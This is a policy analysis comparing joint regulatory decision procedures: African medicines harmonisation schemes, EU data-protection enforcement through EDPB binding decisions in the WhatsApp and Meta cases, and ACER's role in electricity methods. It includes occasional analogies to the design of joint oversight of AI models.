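The East African Community runs joint reviews with seven medicines authorities: one each from Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda, South Sudan and Uganda, and two from Tanzania, because Zanzibar has its own. *Regulatory performance of the East African Community joint assessment procedure* (Mashingia, Ngum and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. A company sends its file to the mainland Tanzanian authority, which checks that it is complete. Two authorities then assess the file one after the other, and Uganda leads the factory inspection. Assessors from all seven authorities meet to discuss the findings and can put up to three rounds of questions to the company.

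Up to this point the process resembles the European one, though it is more thorough in one respect because a second authority always reviews the file. But the Community's Secretariat has no mandate to authorise medicines, so after the recommendation the company has to apply and pay a fee in each country where it wants to sell, as *Industrial perceptions of medicines regulatory harmonization in the East African Community* explains. The national authorities are supposed to finish within three months, but no regional body can register the medicine if they don't.

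In about ten years, the authorities held 25 joint assessments, reviewed about 202 products and recommended 107 of them, according to *Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities*. Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* that applications rose from 9 in 2015 to 44 in 2023, while the median joint review time fell from 553 days to 259.

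The improvement was less steady than it appears from those two figures. Mashingia and colleagues looked at 69 products that the authorities recommended between 2018 and 2021. The median time to a recommendation was 933 days in 2018, no more than about 300 days in 2019 and 2020, and 606 days in 2021. With so few products a year, a handful of slow applications can change the median a lot.

National registration then took a median of seven months instead of three, according to Niyibizi and colleagues. All the applicants surveyed for *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* reported late national approvals, in some cases after a wait of more than a year. Many companies concluded that applying to each country directly was faster. This is a serious weakness in a voluntary scheme, because authorities can share work only on applications that companies choose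 to send them.

The published figures mostly measure delay, so it is unclear how often an authority considered a recommendation and rejected it. A medicine may be missing from a country because the authority disagreed with the recommendation, because it has not yet reviewed the file, or because the company never applied there.

### ZaZiBoNa in southern Africa

Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia founded ZaZiBoNa in 2013. All 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community now belong to it in some form. Nine are active members, meaning they have the capacity to assess medicines and inspect factories, according to *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa*.

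Under ZaZiBoNa, a company applies and pays separately in every country where it wants to sell, and must choose at least two countries to qualify for a joint review. Two lead evaluators examine the file and write a report. Assessors from the active members then discuss the report and agree on a recommendation and a common list of questions.

Even with the common list, national agencies send the company questions about the same product at different times, because ZaZiBoNa isn't a legal authority and relies on them for the administrative steps. *Evaluation of the Good Review Practices* notes that the difference in timing cancels out the benefit of entering several markets at once.

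By December 2021 the members had assessed 333 applications, taking a median of 12 months to reach a recommendation, according to *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency*. That was much faster than some members' own national procedures.

The best figures on registrations after joint assessment come from a 2025 study by Dube-Mwedzi and Suleman, which covers the scheme's first five years. Seven national authorities had registered 152 of the 235 products assessed, or about 65%, according to Medical Brief's *SADC harmonised medicines regulatory initiative a lesson for Africa*. The median time from recommendation to registration was five months, against a target of three, and the range was 4 to 14 months. The other 83 products weren't necessarily cases of countries ignoring good advice, because they may include medicines that the joint review advised against, applications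 that companies withdrew, and recommendations that a country hadn't yet acted on.

Each joint recommendation cost only US$2,768. Companies benefited less from the saving because they still paid every national fee. Of the 13 companies (out of 40) that answered the survey, four were disappointed that the process wasn't cheaper and three that it didn't open several markets at once, but eight said they would keep using it. The sample is small, and companies that had given up on the scheme may have been less likely to reply.

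### What the African Medicines Agency can decide

The African Medicines Agency's founding treaty lets the Kigali-based agency evaluate selected priority medicines, advise on applications, coordinate inspections and give scientific opinions. The agency can't approve a medicine for the continent, so national authorities still decide whether anyone may sell the product.

*The African Medicines Agency* (Ismail, Darko and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a deliberate choice that respects national sovereignty and helped persuade governments to ratify the treaty. The explanation is plausible, although the article isn't independent, since Darko runs the agency. By early 2026, 32 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified the treaty, according to *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health*. Fewer would probably have done so if it had let foreign officials license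 medicines.

The agency's work on medicines builds on a pilot that began in 2023. Eighteen manufacturers put forward 64 products. The organisers selected 24 and dropped three during the first round. African experts assess each product and inspect its factory, and successful products go on a continental list. A national authority can ignore the listing or rely on it instead of repeating the work.

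Under its organisational plan, the agency would have 43 core staff at first and another 150 by 2030. From 2031, the agency is supposed to support mutual recognition between national authorities. A country that wants to move sooner could change its own law to make the agency's findings automatically binding there, without a new treaty.

### What the binding step explains

The European procedure is binding and the African ones are not, but this may not be why the European one works and the African ones are slow. The two groups of countries also differ in staff, money and the quality of applications, and no region has switched from recommendations to binding decisions while everything else stayed the same.

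Whether a recommendation is binding can explain very little of the time taken to reach it. Mashingia's *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative* reports that in the scheme's first years the median joint assessment took 372 days, of which companies used 170 to answer questions. Later delays had similar causes. Makers of generics were slow to supply proof of equivalence, and the Tanzanian authority had too few reviewers to check new files quickly. In 2020, telling a company the result took a median of 140 days, mainly because the Secretariat was slow to approve the official letter. A law making the recommendation binding would not have shortened any of these delays.

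The delay after a recommendation is more relevant, but it too has several causes. Mashingia and colleagues measure it from when the Secretariat informs the national authority to when the authority issues its certificate. Under the procedure, a company has about 60 days after the final recommendation to file its national applications, so the company may cause some of the delay. Fees give it a reason to hesitate, since registering a new medicine costs $2,000 in Tanzania and another $2,000 in Uganda, which may be hard to justify for a product with few buyers.

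Staff shortages look even more important. When Mashingia and colleagues compared the authorities, Burundi had three reviewers, South Sudan four and mainland Tanzania 55. Kenya had 28 reviewers for the 909 applications it received in 2021. A legal deadline wouldn't have given any of them more staff. EU countries had a legal deadline for setting up their AI authorities, and some still missed it.

Of the 19 documents Niyibizi and colleagues reviewed, 12 mentioned a lack of resources as a barrier, 12 mentioned differences in the authorities' level of development, and seven mentioned the lack of binding decisions or full recognition. These counts give a rough indication of how researchers see the problem, but they don't measure how much delay each barrier causes. Niyibizi and colleagues also report that Uganda approved some generics and medicines already cleared by the World Health Organization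 in under 65 days on average, although no regional decision required it to. These were probably among the easier applications. Even so, an authority that has the staff and trusts someone else's assessment can clearly approve medicines quickly without a binding regional decision.

The binding step matters most when a country has examined a medicine and opposes approving it. In Europe, the company eventually gets a decision that the country must accept. In eastern and southern Africa, the company can only try to persuade the country or use whatever appeal national law offers. Most of the documented trouble there is delay, so a binding vote would mainly address refusals, which nobody has shown to be common.

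Slow authorities need other remedies, such as a single application, a shared fee and a default rule like the one for clinical trials.

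## Data protection: a board of national regulators overrules the lead authority

Europe's data protection regulators can settle disputes by binding vote, unlike the African medicines schemes, but their cases can take years. They enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since May 2018 has governed how organisations use personal data in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. When a company operates in several of these countries, one national regulator leads the investigation and drafts a decision, and the others can object. If the lead regulator does not accept an objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national regulators sit, settles the dispute by a vote that binds the lead regulator.

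These regulators investigate services that people already use, rather than approving them before release. They can order changes, ban a practice or impose fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches. Delay usually suits the company, because a messaging service keeps its users while it is under investigation, whereas a drug company loses sales while regulators argue about its application.

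### How a company gets its lead authority

Under Article 56 of the GDPR, the lead evaluator is the "lead supervisory authority", the regulator of the country where the company has its main establishment in the EU, normally its European headquarters. A technology company in effect picks its lead once, when it decides where to put its headquarters, whereas a maker of generic medicines can pick a different lead for each product. Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok all chose Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads many of the best-known cases.

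A regulator counts as a concerned authority if the company has another office in its country, if the company's use of data substantially affects people there, or if someone has complained to it. Practically every regulator in Europe meets this test for a service as popular as WhatsApp. Germany's state authorities can object separately, although Germany has only one vote on the Board. If a case affects people in only one country, that country's regulator can handle it unless the lead authority decides within three weeks to take it over.

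Companies with no establishment in the EU have no lead authority. OpenAI was in this position in spring 2023, when the Italian regulator acted against ChatGPT on its own, as every other regulator could have done. Mondaq reports that the Board responded by setting up a task force to exchange information about enforcement. OpenAI has since made an Irish subsidiary responsible for its European users' data, which gives it a lead authority in Dublin.

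### What counts as an objection

Article 4(24) of the GDPR sets two conditions for a "relevant and reasoned objection". The objection must dispute whether the company broke the GDPR or whether the lead authority's proposed measures comply with it. It must also clearly show how significant a risk the draft decision poses to people's fundamental rights or, where relevant, to the free flow of data within the EU.

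If the lead thinks an objection fails these conditions, it must refer the dispute to the Board, which applies the test itself. EDPB's *Binding decision 1/2021 on the dispute arisen on the draft decision* (2021), the WhatsApp ruling, includes both objections that failed the test and objections that passed. Poland objected to the size of the proposed fine but didn't explain how the draft would affect people's rights, so the Board never considered whether Poland was right. Hungary argued that treating WhatsApp's conduct as merely negligent would set a precedent for other companies that fail to inform people, and its objection passed.

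The Board then ruled against Hungary on the substance. It found no objective evidence that WhatsApp had meant to break the law, and it kept the finding of negligence.

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because an authority has to show what would go wrong if the draft became final. A similar rule for AI authorities would exclude an objection that a lead evaluator's tests were untidy, but admit an objection that the tests had missed a way of getting weapons advice out of the model.

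### From a draft to a binding vote

Articles 60 and 65 take a disputed case through seven steps.

1. **Draft.** The lead investigates, shares relevant information and submits a draft decision to the concerned authorities "without delay". Article 60 doesn't turn that phrase into a number of days.
2. **Objections.** The concerned authorities have four weeks to object. If none does, the law treats them as agreeing, and the draft binds them and the lead.
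3. **Revision.** If the lead accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to object to that.
4. **Referral.** If the lead rejects an objection, it must refer the dispute to the Board. Article 60 sets no deadline for this either.
5. **First vote.** The Board has one month to adopt a decision by a two-thirds majority of its members. The chair can add a second month if the case is complex.
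6. **Second vote.** If the Board still has no decision, it has two more weeks to adopt one by simple majority. The chair's vote breaks a tie.
7. **Final decision.** The lead has one month after the Board notifies it to issue a final decision that follows the Board's.

While the Board deliberates, none of the authorities may adopt its own decision on the disputed points. The heads of the 27 national authorities vote, and the European Data Protection Supervisor votes on some questions. The Commission and the three non-EU countries take part without a vote.

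Lowering the required majority over time is a good way to avoid deadlock. Members first have up to two months to find a position that a larger majority can support, and those holding out know that a bare majority will soon be enough. The deadline is less strict than it appears, however, because under the Board's own rules the first month begins only when the chair and the lead authority agree that the file is complete.

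### Why the lead still signs

The Board addresses its decision to regulators, as Article 65 requires, and orders the lead authority to change its draft. The lead authority then issues the final decision to the company. The final Meta decision of May 2023 (Data Protection Commission, 2023) therefore names Helen Dixon, then Ireland's commissioner, as the decision-maker, although her office had opposed the fine it imposed. The EU's electricity agency, by contrast, signs its own decisions.

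Having the lead authority sign the final decision has practical advantages. It can already fine a company and collect the money under its own country's law, so the Board needs no enforcement staff. The company also keeps dealing with the officials who know its file. If the authorities reject a complaint, the regulator that received it signs the rejection, so someone who complained in Vienna can appeal in Vienna.

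The drawback is that no one takes full responsibility for the result. The Irish regulator has to defend in an Irish court a penalty it thought excessive, while the members who voted for the penalty aren't named on the decision. A health or digital minister could similarly disclaim responsibility to voters for a model that a board had forced their country to admit.

### The urgent route

Article 66 lets a concerned authority act first in exceptional circumstances, if it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. It can adopt measures on its own territory for up to three months, and it must tell the other authorities why. It can then ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. Any authority can also request one when the competent regulator has failed to take appropriate action on an urgent matter. The Board must decide within two weeks, by simple majority.

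Two attempts to use this route against Meta's companies had different results. In May 2021 the Hamburg regulator barred Facebook from using data about German WhatsApp users for its own purposes, then asked the Board to make the ban final across Europe. The Board wasn't convinced that the matter was urgent and called on Ireland's regulator to investigate. In July 2023 Norway's regulator temporarily banned Meta from targeting advertisements at Norwegians based on their behaviour unless it had proper legal grounds. That October the Board told Ireland's regulator to impose a ban throughout the GDPR's territory within two weeks.

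Even a member without a vote on the Board, such as Norway, can use the procedure. The AI Act gives national authorities no such interim power over the systems the AI Office supervises.

### WhatsApp: a larger fine

The Irish regulator opened its investigation of WhatsApp on 10 December 2018. It examined whether the service told people clearly enough what it did with their data, including people who had never signed up but whose phone numbers were in a user's address book. In its draft decision, the regulator found serious failings and estimated that users had received 59% of the information the law entitled them to, and non-users none. According to Hunton's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations*, the draft proposed a fine of €30–50 million.

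Eight authorities objected: those of France, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Portugal, the German federal authority and that of the state of Baden-Württemberg. They agreed with Ireland that WhatsApp had broken the law, but they thought it had committed more violations than Ireland had found and that the penalty was too small. The German federal authority calculated that the fine came to at most 11 cents per affected person.

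One technical dispute concerned how WhatsApp stored non-users' phone numbers. It converted them into "lossy hashes", shortened codes that can each match more than one number, and stored these alongside the numbers of the users who had those contacts. Ireland considered the result anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. Authorities in six countries disagreed. The EDPB sided with them and ruled that the hashes, together with the users' numbers, were personal data.

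The Board also ordered Ireland to add several infringements, including a breach of the GDPR's general principle of transparency, and to halve the time WhatsApp had to comply, from six months to three. On the fine, it gave Ireland a method:

- count the worldwide turnover of the whole corporate group;
- use turnover to help set the amount, as well as to check that it stays below the legal maximum;
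- take every infringement into account instead of only the gravest;
- set a higher amount than the draft.

It didn't name a figure. Ireland settled on €225 million, at least four and a half times its own proposal.

Some objections failed because Ireland hadn't collected the evidence. Germany argued that WhatsApp had no legal basis for processing non-users' data, and Hungary argued that the company collected more data than it needed. The Board found both objections admissible but couldn't decide either point from the file. A lead authority therefore influences the result before the vote by choosing what to investigate.

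The Data Protection Commission (2021) announced the fine on 2 September 2021, almost 33 months after the case opened. Ireland spent more than 24 of those months on the investigation and the draft, which the other authorities received on 24 December 2020. Objections and attempts at compromise took another five months. Italy withdrew one objection after reading Ireland's explanation, but no single compromise satisfied everyone. The Board decided on 28 July 2021, eight weeks after the referral and about six weeks after the file was complete.

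### Meta: a fine the lead had not proposed

The Meta case was about sending Facebook users' data to the United States. In July 2020 the Court of Justice struck down the main legal arrangement for such transfers, partly because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Meta kept transferring data under standard contract clauses. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry that August and concluded that the clauses didn't solve the problem and that the transfers infringed the GDPR (Data Protection Commission, 2023).

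Ireland proposed ordering Meta to suspend the transfers, without a fine. The objecting regulators, in Austria, France, Germany and Spain, agreed that Meta had infringed the law but wanted a fine, and some also wanted an order covering data that Meta had already sent. Ireland replied that measures beyond the suspension would exceed what was "appropriate, proportionate and necessary", according to Compliance Chief 360's *Meta Fined a Record $1.3 Billion for EU Data Protection Violations*.

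On 13 April 2023 the Board ordered both additional measures. It also required Ireland to start its calculation of the fine at between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum, according to the EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023). Meta's revenue in 2022 was about $117 billion, so the maximum was roughly $4.7 billion and the lowest starting point exceeded $900 million. The Irish regulator signed its final decision on 12 May, 29 days after the Board's, and fined Meta €1.2 billion.

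Matheson's *EU-US Data Transfers Back in the Spotlight Following Record €1.2bn Fine* describes two orders issued alongside the fine, which gave Meta five months to suspend the transfers and six to stop unlawfully processing the data, including storing it in the United States. Before either deadline, the Commission approved a new legal arrangement for transatlantic transfers, and Facebook's transfers continued. The case had again taken about 33 months from opening to announcement.

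Meta complained that the Board had overruled the lead's multi-year inquiry without giving the company a right to be heard (BetaNews' *Meta hit with record €1.2 billion fine* (2023)). In the WhatsApp case, the Board had relied on the company's written comments to the Irish regulator on the objections. It checked that WhatsApp had seen all the documents and that its replies were in the file. A company can answer the objections this way, but it can't respond to the Board's own reasoning before the vote. Meta's complaint has some merit on that point, especially when the result is a billion-euro penalty that the investigating regulator had advised against.

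Ireland's complaint about being overruled is weaker. The objectors disagreed about what should follow from the facts Ireland had spent years establishing, not about the facts themselves. Knowing the case best doesn't give a regulator much more authority on that question.

### Can the Board order a new investigation?

In December 2022 the Board settled three more disputes over Irish drafts. The resulting fines were €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram, according to the EDPB's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023), and €5.5 million for WhatsApp. The Board also told Ireland to carry out new investigations. The WhatsApp investigation was to cover all of the service's data processing, including any use of sensitive data or use of data for behavioural advertising.

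Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2023) publicly objected that the Board had "purported to direct" a fresh investigation, and asked the EU's General Court to annul the instructions. It argued that the Board could resolve disputes about a draft but couldn't send a national regulator to investigate matters the draft hadn't examined.

The General Court dismissed all three cases on 29 January 2025. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that, in the Court's view, the Board can order further investigation and a new decision if the original has gaps or insufficient analysis. Ireland had also argued that such orders would undermine the system of a single lead authority for each company. The Court replied that the system was never meant to take precedence over protecting people's data, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

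The judgment deals with the gap that had caused Germany and Hungary to fail in the first WhatsApp case. If the Board could rule only on what the lead authority had chosen to examine, the lead could keep an issue from a vote by not investigating it. Ireland's concern about resources is still reasonable, because the Board can now commit another authority's staff to a large inquiry without paying for it. A joint procedure for AI models would need the same power to require further investigation, since if the lead evaluator never tested a model's hacking ability, the others would have no evidence on which to judge it. It would be fairer if authorities that asked for extra tests also supplied some of the testers.

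### Where a company can appeal

WhatsApp challenged the Board's 2021 decision before the General Court, which refused to hear the case. The court held that the Board's decision was only an intermediate step and that WhatsApp should contest Ireland's final decision in an Irish court.

The Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 10 February 2026. Its press release, *GDPR* (2026), gives the main reasons. The decision settled the Board's position on every question referred to it, and the national authorities couldn't change the result. The decision therefore directly changed WhatsApp's legal position, even though it was addressed to regulators. The Court sent the case back to the General Court to decide whether the Board had been right.

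The ruling lets a company challenge the Board's decision in a court that can annul it, which an Irish court can't do. But the company may now need two sets of proceedings, one in Luxembourg against the Board's findings and one in a national court against what the lead authority decided itself, such as the exact amount of the fine. Under older EU case law, a company that clearly could have challenged the findings in Luxembourg but missed the two-month deadline may be unable to dispute them later in a national court.

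WhatsApp needed four and a half years just to establish that it could bring its case. Foo (2026), in *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine*, adds that several other appeals were waiting for the courts to clarify how regulators had calculated the penalty. Countries that design a joint procedure for AI could name the competent court in the treaty or statute to avoid a similar delay in establishing whether a case can be brought.

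### Does the lead authority stall?

Critics have long accused Ireland of protecting the companies whose European headquarters it hosts, or at least of acting too slowly on cases against them. In 2021 it had 196 cross-border cases and had produced draft decisions in four, according to figures cited by the Dublin think tank IIEA. Before the WhatsApp case, it had imposed one cross-border fine. Also in 2021, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the Commission to take legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR properly.

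The complaint identifies a real fault in the design. Concerned authorities can object only once a draft exists, so a lead authority can avoid a Board decision by never finishing its draft. Article 66 offers a way around this only in urgent cases, and Hamburg's experience suggests that the Board doesn't readily accept that a case is urgent.

Defenders of Ireland's regulator point to the procedure it has to follow. An investigator writes a report and a separate decision-maker then considers it, which makes a successful appeal less likely. Companies must have a chance to respond, and WhatsApp made five rounds of submissions. Large companies also sue, and Facebook's challenge in the Irish High Court halted the inquiry into its data transfers to the United States until May 2021.

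The WhatsApp timeline supports this defence only in part. Four of the five rounds have known start and end dates, and together they took about five of the 33 months. Another seven and a half months passed between the start of the decision-making stage in October 2019 and the first preliminary draft, with no recorded submission from the company. This gap shows that the company's right to reply wasn't the main cause of the delay. It doesn't prove that the Irish regulator delayed deliberately, because the pandemic began during that period and the regulator had other large cases.

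Very few cases reach a binding vote. By the end of 2023, the Board had adopted nine ordinary binding decisions under Article 65, eight of them about Irish drafts, while lead authorities across Europe had circulated more than a thousand drafts. On this measure, the regulators settle more than 99% of cases among themselves. But the measure only includes cases in which the lead authority produced a draft, so it leaves out the 192 Irish cases without one in 2021. Some objectors also give up or accept a compromise, as they do in medicines regulation.

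Leniency is easier to detect than stalling. In both the WhatsApp and the Meta case, other regulators wanted a heavier penalty than Ireland did, and a majority agreed with them. The disputed cases aren't representative of Ireland's work, since regulators refer only drafts that someone objects to. But they involve some of the largest companies Ireland supervises, and without the vote, Meta would have paid no fine for its data transfers.

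### The 2025 procedural regulation

The EU responded to the delays with Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, published on 12 December 2025. It came into force on 1 January 2026 (McMahon, *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*) but applies only from 2 April 2027 (Arthur Cox, 2025). Even then it won't speed up the current backlog, because it covers only complaints lodged and investigations opened after that date, according to Matheson's *New Era for Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*.

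The regulation sets common criteria for accepting complaints, so that a complaint valid in Austria isn't rejected on a formality in Ireland. It also strengthens the procedural rights of complainants and companies. Its most visible change is to set time limits for investigations, which will be 15 months, with a possible extension of 12, and 12 months for simpler cases, according to CADE's *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement*.

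Even the new deadline gives lead authorities a lot of time. Ireland took about 24 and a half months to produce its WhatsApp draft, which would exceed the 15-month limit but fall within the extended limit of 27 months. The deadline's effect will depend largely on how often lead authorities use the extension and whether anyone acts when they miss the deadline.

A less prominent change, which may do more good, will require the lead authority to send the others a summary of the key issues within three months, so they can comment early in the investigation. In the WhatsApp case, six countries' authorities disputed whether hashed phone numbers were personal data, and Germany thought the inquiry was too narrow. Ireland received those objections after two years of work. Under the new rules, it could have heard them in the first few months, when widening the investigation would have been much easier.

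## Electricity: an agency decides when regulators cannot agree

When several EU energy regulators have to approve a common rule for cross-border electricity trade, they have six months to agree. If they don't, the decision passes to ACER, the EU Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators. This prevents the kind of stalling that is possible in data protection, where the authority leading a case can keep it from the board's binding vote by never finishing a draft.

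Most of these rules are methods of calculation, so ACER isn't approving products. The closest equivalent for AI would be a common method for testing frontier models, which authorities would need before they could jointly judge any particular model.

### Why neighbours need a common method

Electricity spreads across every available path in a grid, regardless of the sales contract. If a French factory buys power from a German wind farm, some of it flows through Dutch and Belgian lines. Grid operators must therefore calculate in advance how much power traders can send between countries without overloading any line. An operator that made this calculation alone could reserve most of its capacity for domestic customers and tell its neighbours that little was left.

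Between 2015 and 2017 the Commission adopted four regulations that require common methods for such questions, according to *De facto rule-making below the level of implementing acts*. Grid operators draft the methods and national regulators approve them. The methods are binding and, though technical, have significant economic effects, as Hancher and Rumpf point out in *Balancing power*. A method for calculating capacity affects which countries can import cheap power, and a method for sharing costs determines who pays when lines are congested.

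### How regulators lose a decision

Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/942 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), on EUR-Lex, methods for the whole EU generally go straight to ACER. A method for one region goes to that region's regulators, who must agree unanimously. They have six months from when the last of them receives the proposal, and they can jointly ask for up to six more.

The case passes to ACER if the deadline expires without agreement, or earlier if the regulators jointly ask it to decide. ACER then has six months to decide, so a disputed method can take a year and a half in total. ACER must consult the regulators and grid operators concerned, and it can adopt an interim decision to protect the power supply.

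ACER can also step in when the regulators agree. Its director or its Board of Regulators can require them to hand over a proposal that would tangibly affect the energy market or security of supply outside their region.

Legislators were more cautious about later rules. If the Commission gave regulators a joint decision through a delegated act (a type of secondary law) adopted after July 2019, the agency can take over only when at least 60% of them ask it to. If only two regulators are involved, either can ask. A few objectors therefore can't stop the agency from deciding, but if most regulators prefer no decision, there may be none.

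### Who decides inside ACER

Each Member State's regulator has one representative and one vote on the Board of Regulators. The Commission attends without a vote, and members may not take instructions from their governments. The Board decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present, or 18 votes if all 27 attend.

The director drafts and signs ACER's decision, but can't adopt it without the Board's favourable opinion. If the Board wants changes, the director must take them into account and explain in writing any that the new draft leaves out. The director can also withdraw a draft. Neither side can decide alone, and the regulation doesn't provide a default outcome if they still disagree when ACER's six months end.

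Regulators who failed to agree unanimously as a region get a second vote, in a larger group and under an easier voting rule. Portugal's regulator, for example, votes on how Austria and Hungary calculate their capacity. It has less at stake than they do, which may make it more impartial but also gives it less reason to study the case.

### Appeals

Anyone can appeal an ACER decision that is addressed to them or that directly and individually concerns them. National regulators can appeal too. Appeals go to ACER's Board of Appeal and must be filed within two months. The Board has six members, chosen from current or former senior staff of energy regulators, competition authorities and similar institutions, and they may hold no other position in ACER. At the European Medicines Agency, by contrast, the committee that issued an opinion also reconsiders it.

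At least four of the six members of ACER's Board of Appeal must support a ruling, which is due within four months. The board can confirm ACER's decision or send it back, but it can't write a new one. The decision normally stays in force during the appeal. The losing side can go to the EU courts only after this stage.

In June 2025 the EU's General Court limited this route. It held that ACER's acts of general application, which set rules for the whole market, can be challenged only in court. Burelli argues that the distinction leaves gaps in the protection of private companies.

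### The Core dispute

The Core region originally covered 13 countries, from France to Romania. In September 2017 its grid operators proposed two methods for calculating cross-border capacity, one for power traded a day ahead and one for power traded on the same day. The regulators asked for changes, and the operators sent amended versions in June 2018. By late August the regulators had told ACER that they couldn't agree.

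The regulators had divided the amended proposals into 29 points and approved 19 of them (General Court, 2022). They couldn't fully settle some questions, including how to prevent discrimination between domestic and cross-border trade.

This problem centres on lines inside a country, because cross-border trade puts load on them too. An operator may therefore want to count an internal line as "critical" and limit trade when the line would otherwise overload. Neighbouring countries may reply that the country has built too few lines, or treats too large an area as a single price zone, and should solve the problem at home. Germany had a lot at stake because it has much wind power in the north, heavy demand in the south and too few lines between them.

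ACER issued its decision on 21 February 2019. Operators that wanted to count an internal line had to show that this was the most economically efficient way to deal with the congestion. They had to compare it with alternatives, such as redrawing price zones, and show that they had explored these early enough to use them. ACER's *Decision No 07/2026* (2026), which quotes the clauses, also mentions a duty to assess a threshold of 10% or higher for leaving lines out. At 10%, a line that carried at most 8 megawatts of any extra 100 traded between two zones would be left out of the calculation.

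The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, appealed to the Board of Appeal and lost in July 2019. It then went to the General Court, where it argued mainly that ACER should have ruled only on the 10 disputed points and that the clauses on internal lines had to comply with a new EU electricity law.

In September 2022 the Court rejected the first argument. When regulators fail to agree, the whole case passes to ACER, because settling a disputed point may require changing an agreed one. Partial agreements don't bind ACER, and it can rewrite the operators' proposal. The Court considered that national regulators still had a central role, since ACER needs the favourable opinion of their Board.

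The Bundesnetzagentur won on the second argument. The new law had entered into force on 4 July 2019, a week before the Board of Appeal ruled, but the Board had refused to apply it because ACER's original decision predated it. The Court held that the Board had to apply the rules in force on the day it ruled, and annulled the Board's ruling.

The Board of Appeal reconsidered the case and in July 2023 confirmed ACER's decision again. This time the German government sued alongside its regulator, and in October 2025 they won on the substance. Under EU law, the test is whether cross-border trade significantly influences an internal line, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls a decision of ACER* (2025). ACER wasn't entitled to add an economic test, even if it believed other solutions were more efficient than the one legislators had chosen.

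The Board of Appeal sent the case back in March 2026. In June, more than seven years after adopting the clauses, ACER deleted them and kept the rest of the method. Appeals don't suspend ACER's decisions, so the region had a common method legally in force during the litigation.

Two other Core decisions were also challenged. In 2022 the Board of Appeal sent back ACER's method for long-term capacity after the Polish grid operator challenged it, and ACER replaced the method in January 2023, according to ACER's *Decision No 09/2026* (2026). In September 2024 the General Court annulled the Board of Appeal's approval of a method for sharing congestion costs. French, German and Polish regulators and grid operators had brought those cases, according to Agence Europe's *General Court interprets EU rules on allocation of cross-border costs*.

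ACER can therefore end a deadlock within months, but the losing countries may contest its decision for years. A similar delay would be tolerable for a common AI test method, which authorities can correct later, but much worse for the release of a model's weights.

### What an EU agency may decide

The EU treaties name the institutions that hold power, and agencies such as ACER aren't among them. The Court of Justice's 1958 Meroni judgment set the basic limit on giving power to other bodies. The High Authority, which then ran Europe's coal and steel market, had let two private-law bodies manage a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment and won.

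The Court held that an institution can delegate clearly defined executive powers, as long as a court can check their use against objective criteria. It can't delegate wide discretion to make economic policy, because that would move responsibility for political choices to a body that the treaty did not make answerable for them.

The short-selling judgment of 2014 (case C-270/12) showed how much room this leaves. Short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less. A 2012 law allowed ESMA, the EU's securities markets agency, to restrict short selling in an emergency, and Britain asked the Court to strike down that power.

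The Court refused. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to financial markets or financial stability, and only if national authorities hadn't dealt with it adequately. It also had to consult other bodies, and its measures were temporary. These conditions were precise enough for judges to check whether ESMA had stayed within its powers. An EU agency can therefore make binding decisions that require difficult expert judgement, provided the legislation sets the conditions.

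An EU agency for AI could probably decide whether a model exceeds a risk threshold that legislators have defined, such as a limit on how much it can help a novice make a pathogen. A power to refuse any model the agency considered too dangerous, without further criteria, would be much easier to challenge. Legislators would have to write the criteria themselves or leave the final decision to the Commission, as they did for medicines. Countries outside the EU wouldn't face this limit, though their constitutions may contain others.

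### How often regulators agree

ACER decided the first version of all four Core methods discussed here, which cover day-ahead capacity, same-day capacity, long-term capacity and cost sharing, but the regulators themselves agreed on the first three amendments to the day-ahead method. In July 2026, the Board of Regulators had three more Core decisions on the agenda of a single meeting (ACER, 2026).

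This small tally probably overstates disagreement in Europe as a whole, because these methods affect a lot of money and every regulator in a large region has to agree. Counting ACER's decisions on EU-wide methods wouldn't fairly measure disagreement either, since those methods now go to ACER even when nobody disagrees.

Regulators missed their May 2016 deadline for dividing Europe into regions, so ACER had to decide. They did approve a plan for linking national power markets, but they requested amendments twice and took 14 months from the first submission, according to *Implementation of CACM GL* (2017), a status report by ENTSO-E, the association of grid operators.

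Weak incentives were one cause of delay. The European Court of Auditors concluded in January 2023 that another was the Commission's own rules, which had been too unclear and had made harmonisation complex and slow. ACER (2023) replied that it would have welcomed a more balanced account of what Europe had achieved.

### Does the threat of losing the decision work?

The prospect of losing control should in principle push regulators to compromise, but those in the Core region have recently been quick to give it up. ENTSO-E's *Core/CE CG & IN STK Forum* (2026) records that operators proposed an amendment to the long-term method on 19 January 2026 and that the regulators referred it to ACER in February.

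The fourth amendment to the day-ahead method, described in ACER's *Decision No 10/2026* (2026), followed a similar course. It contained ten changes, and the regulators agreed on nine. Only the Slovak regulator opposed the tenth, which would stop the calculation from automatically making room for capacity that operators had already sold under long-term contracts. It argued that the new long-term method wasn't truly coordinated, and that countries shouldn't have to share the resulting losses on those terms.

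The last regulator received the proposed amendment on 27 January, so the regulators had until late July to agree. They jointly referred it to ACER on 30 March, and ACER approved it with revisions on 16 July, before the regulators' own deadline.

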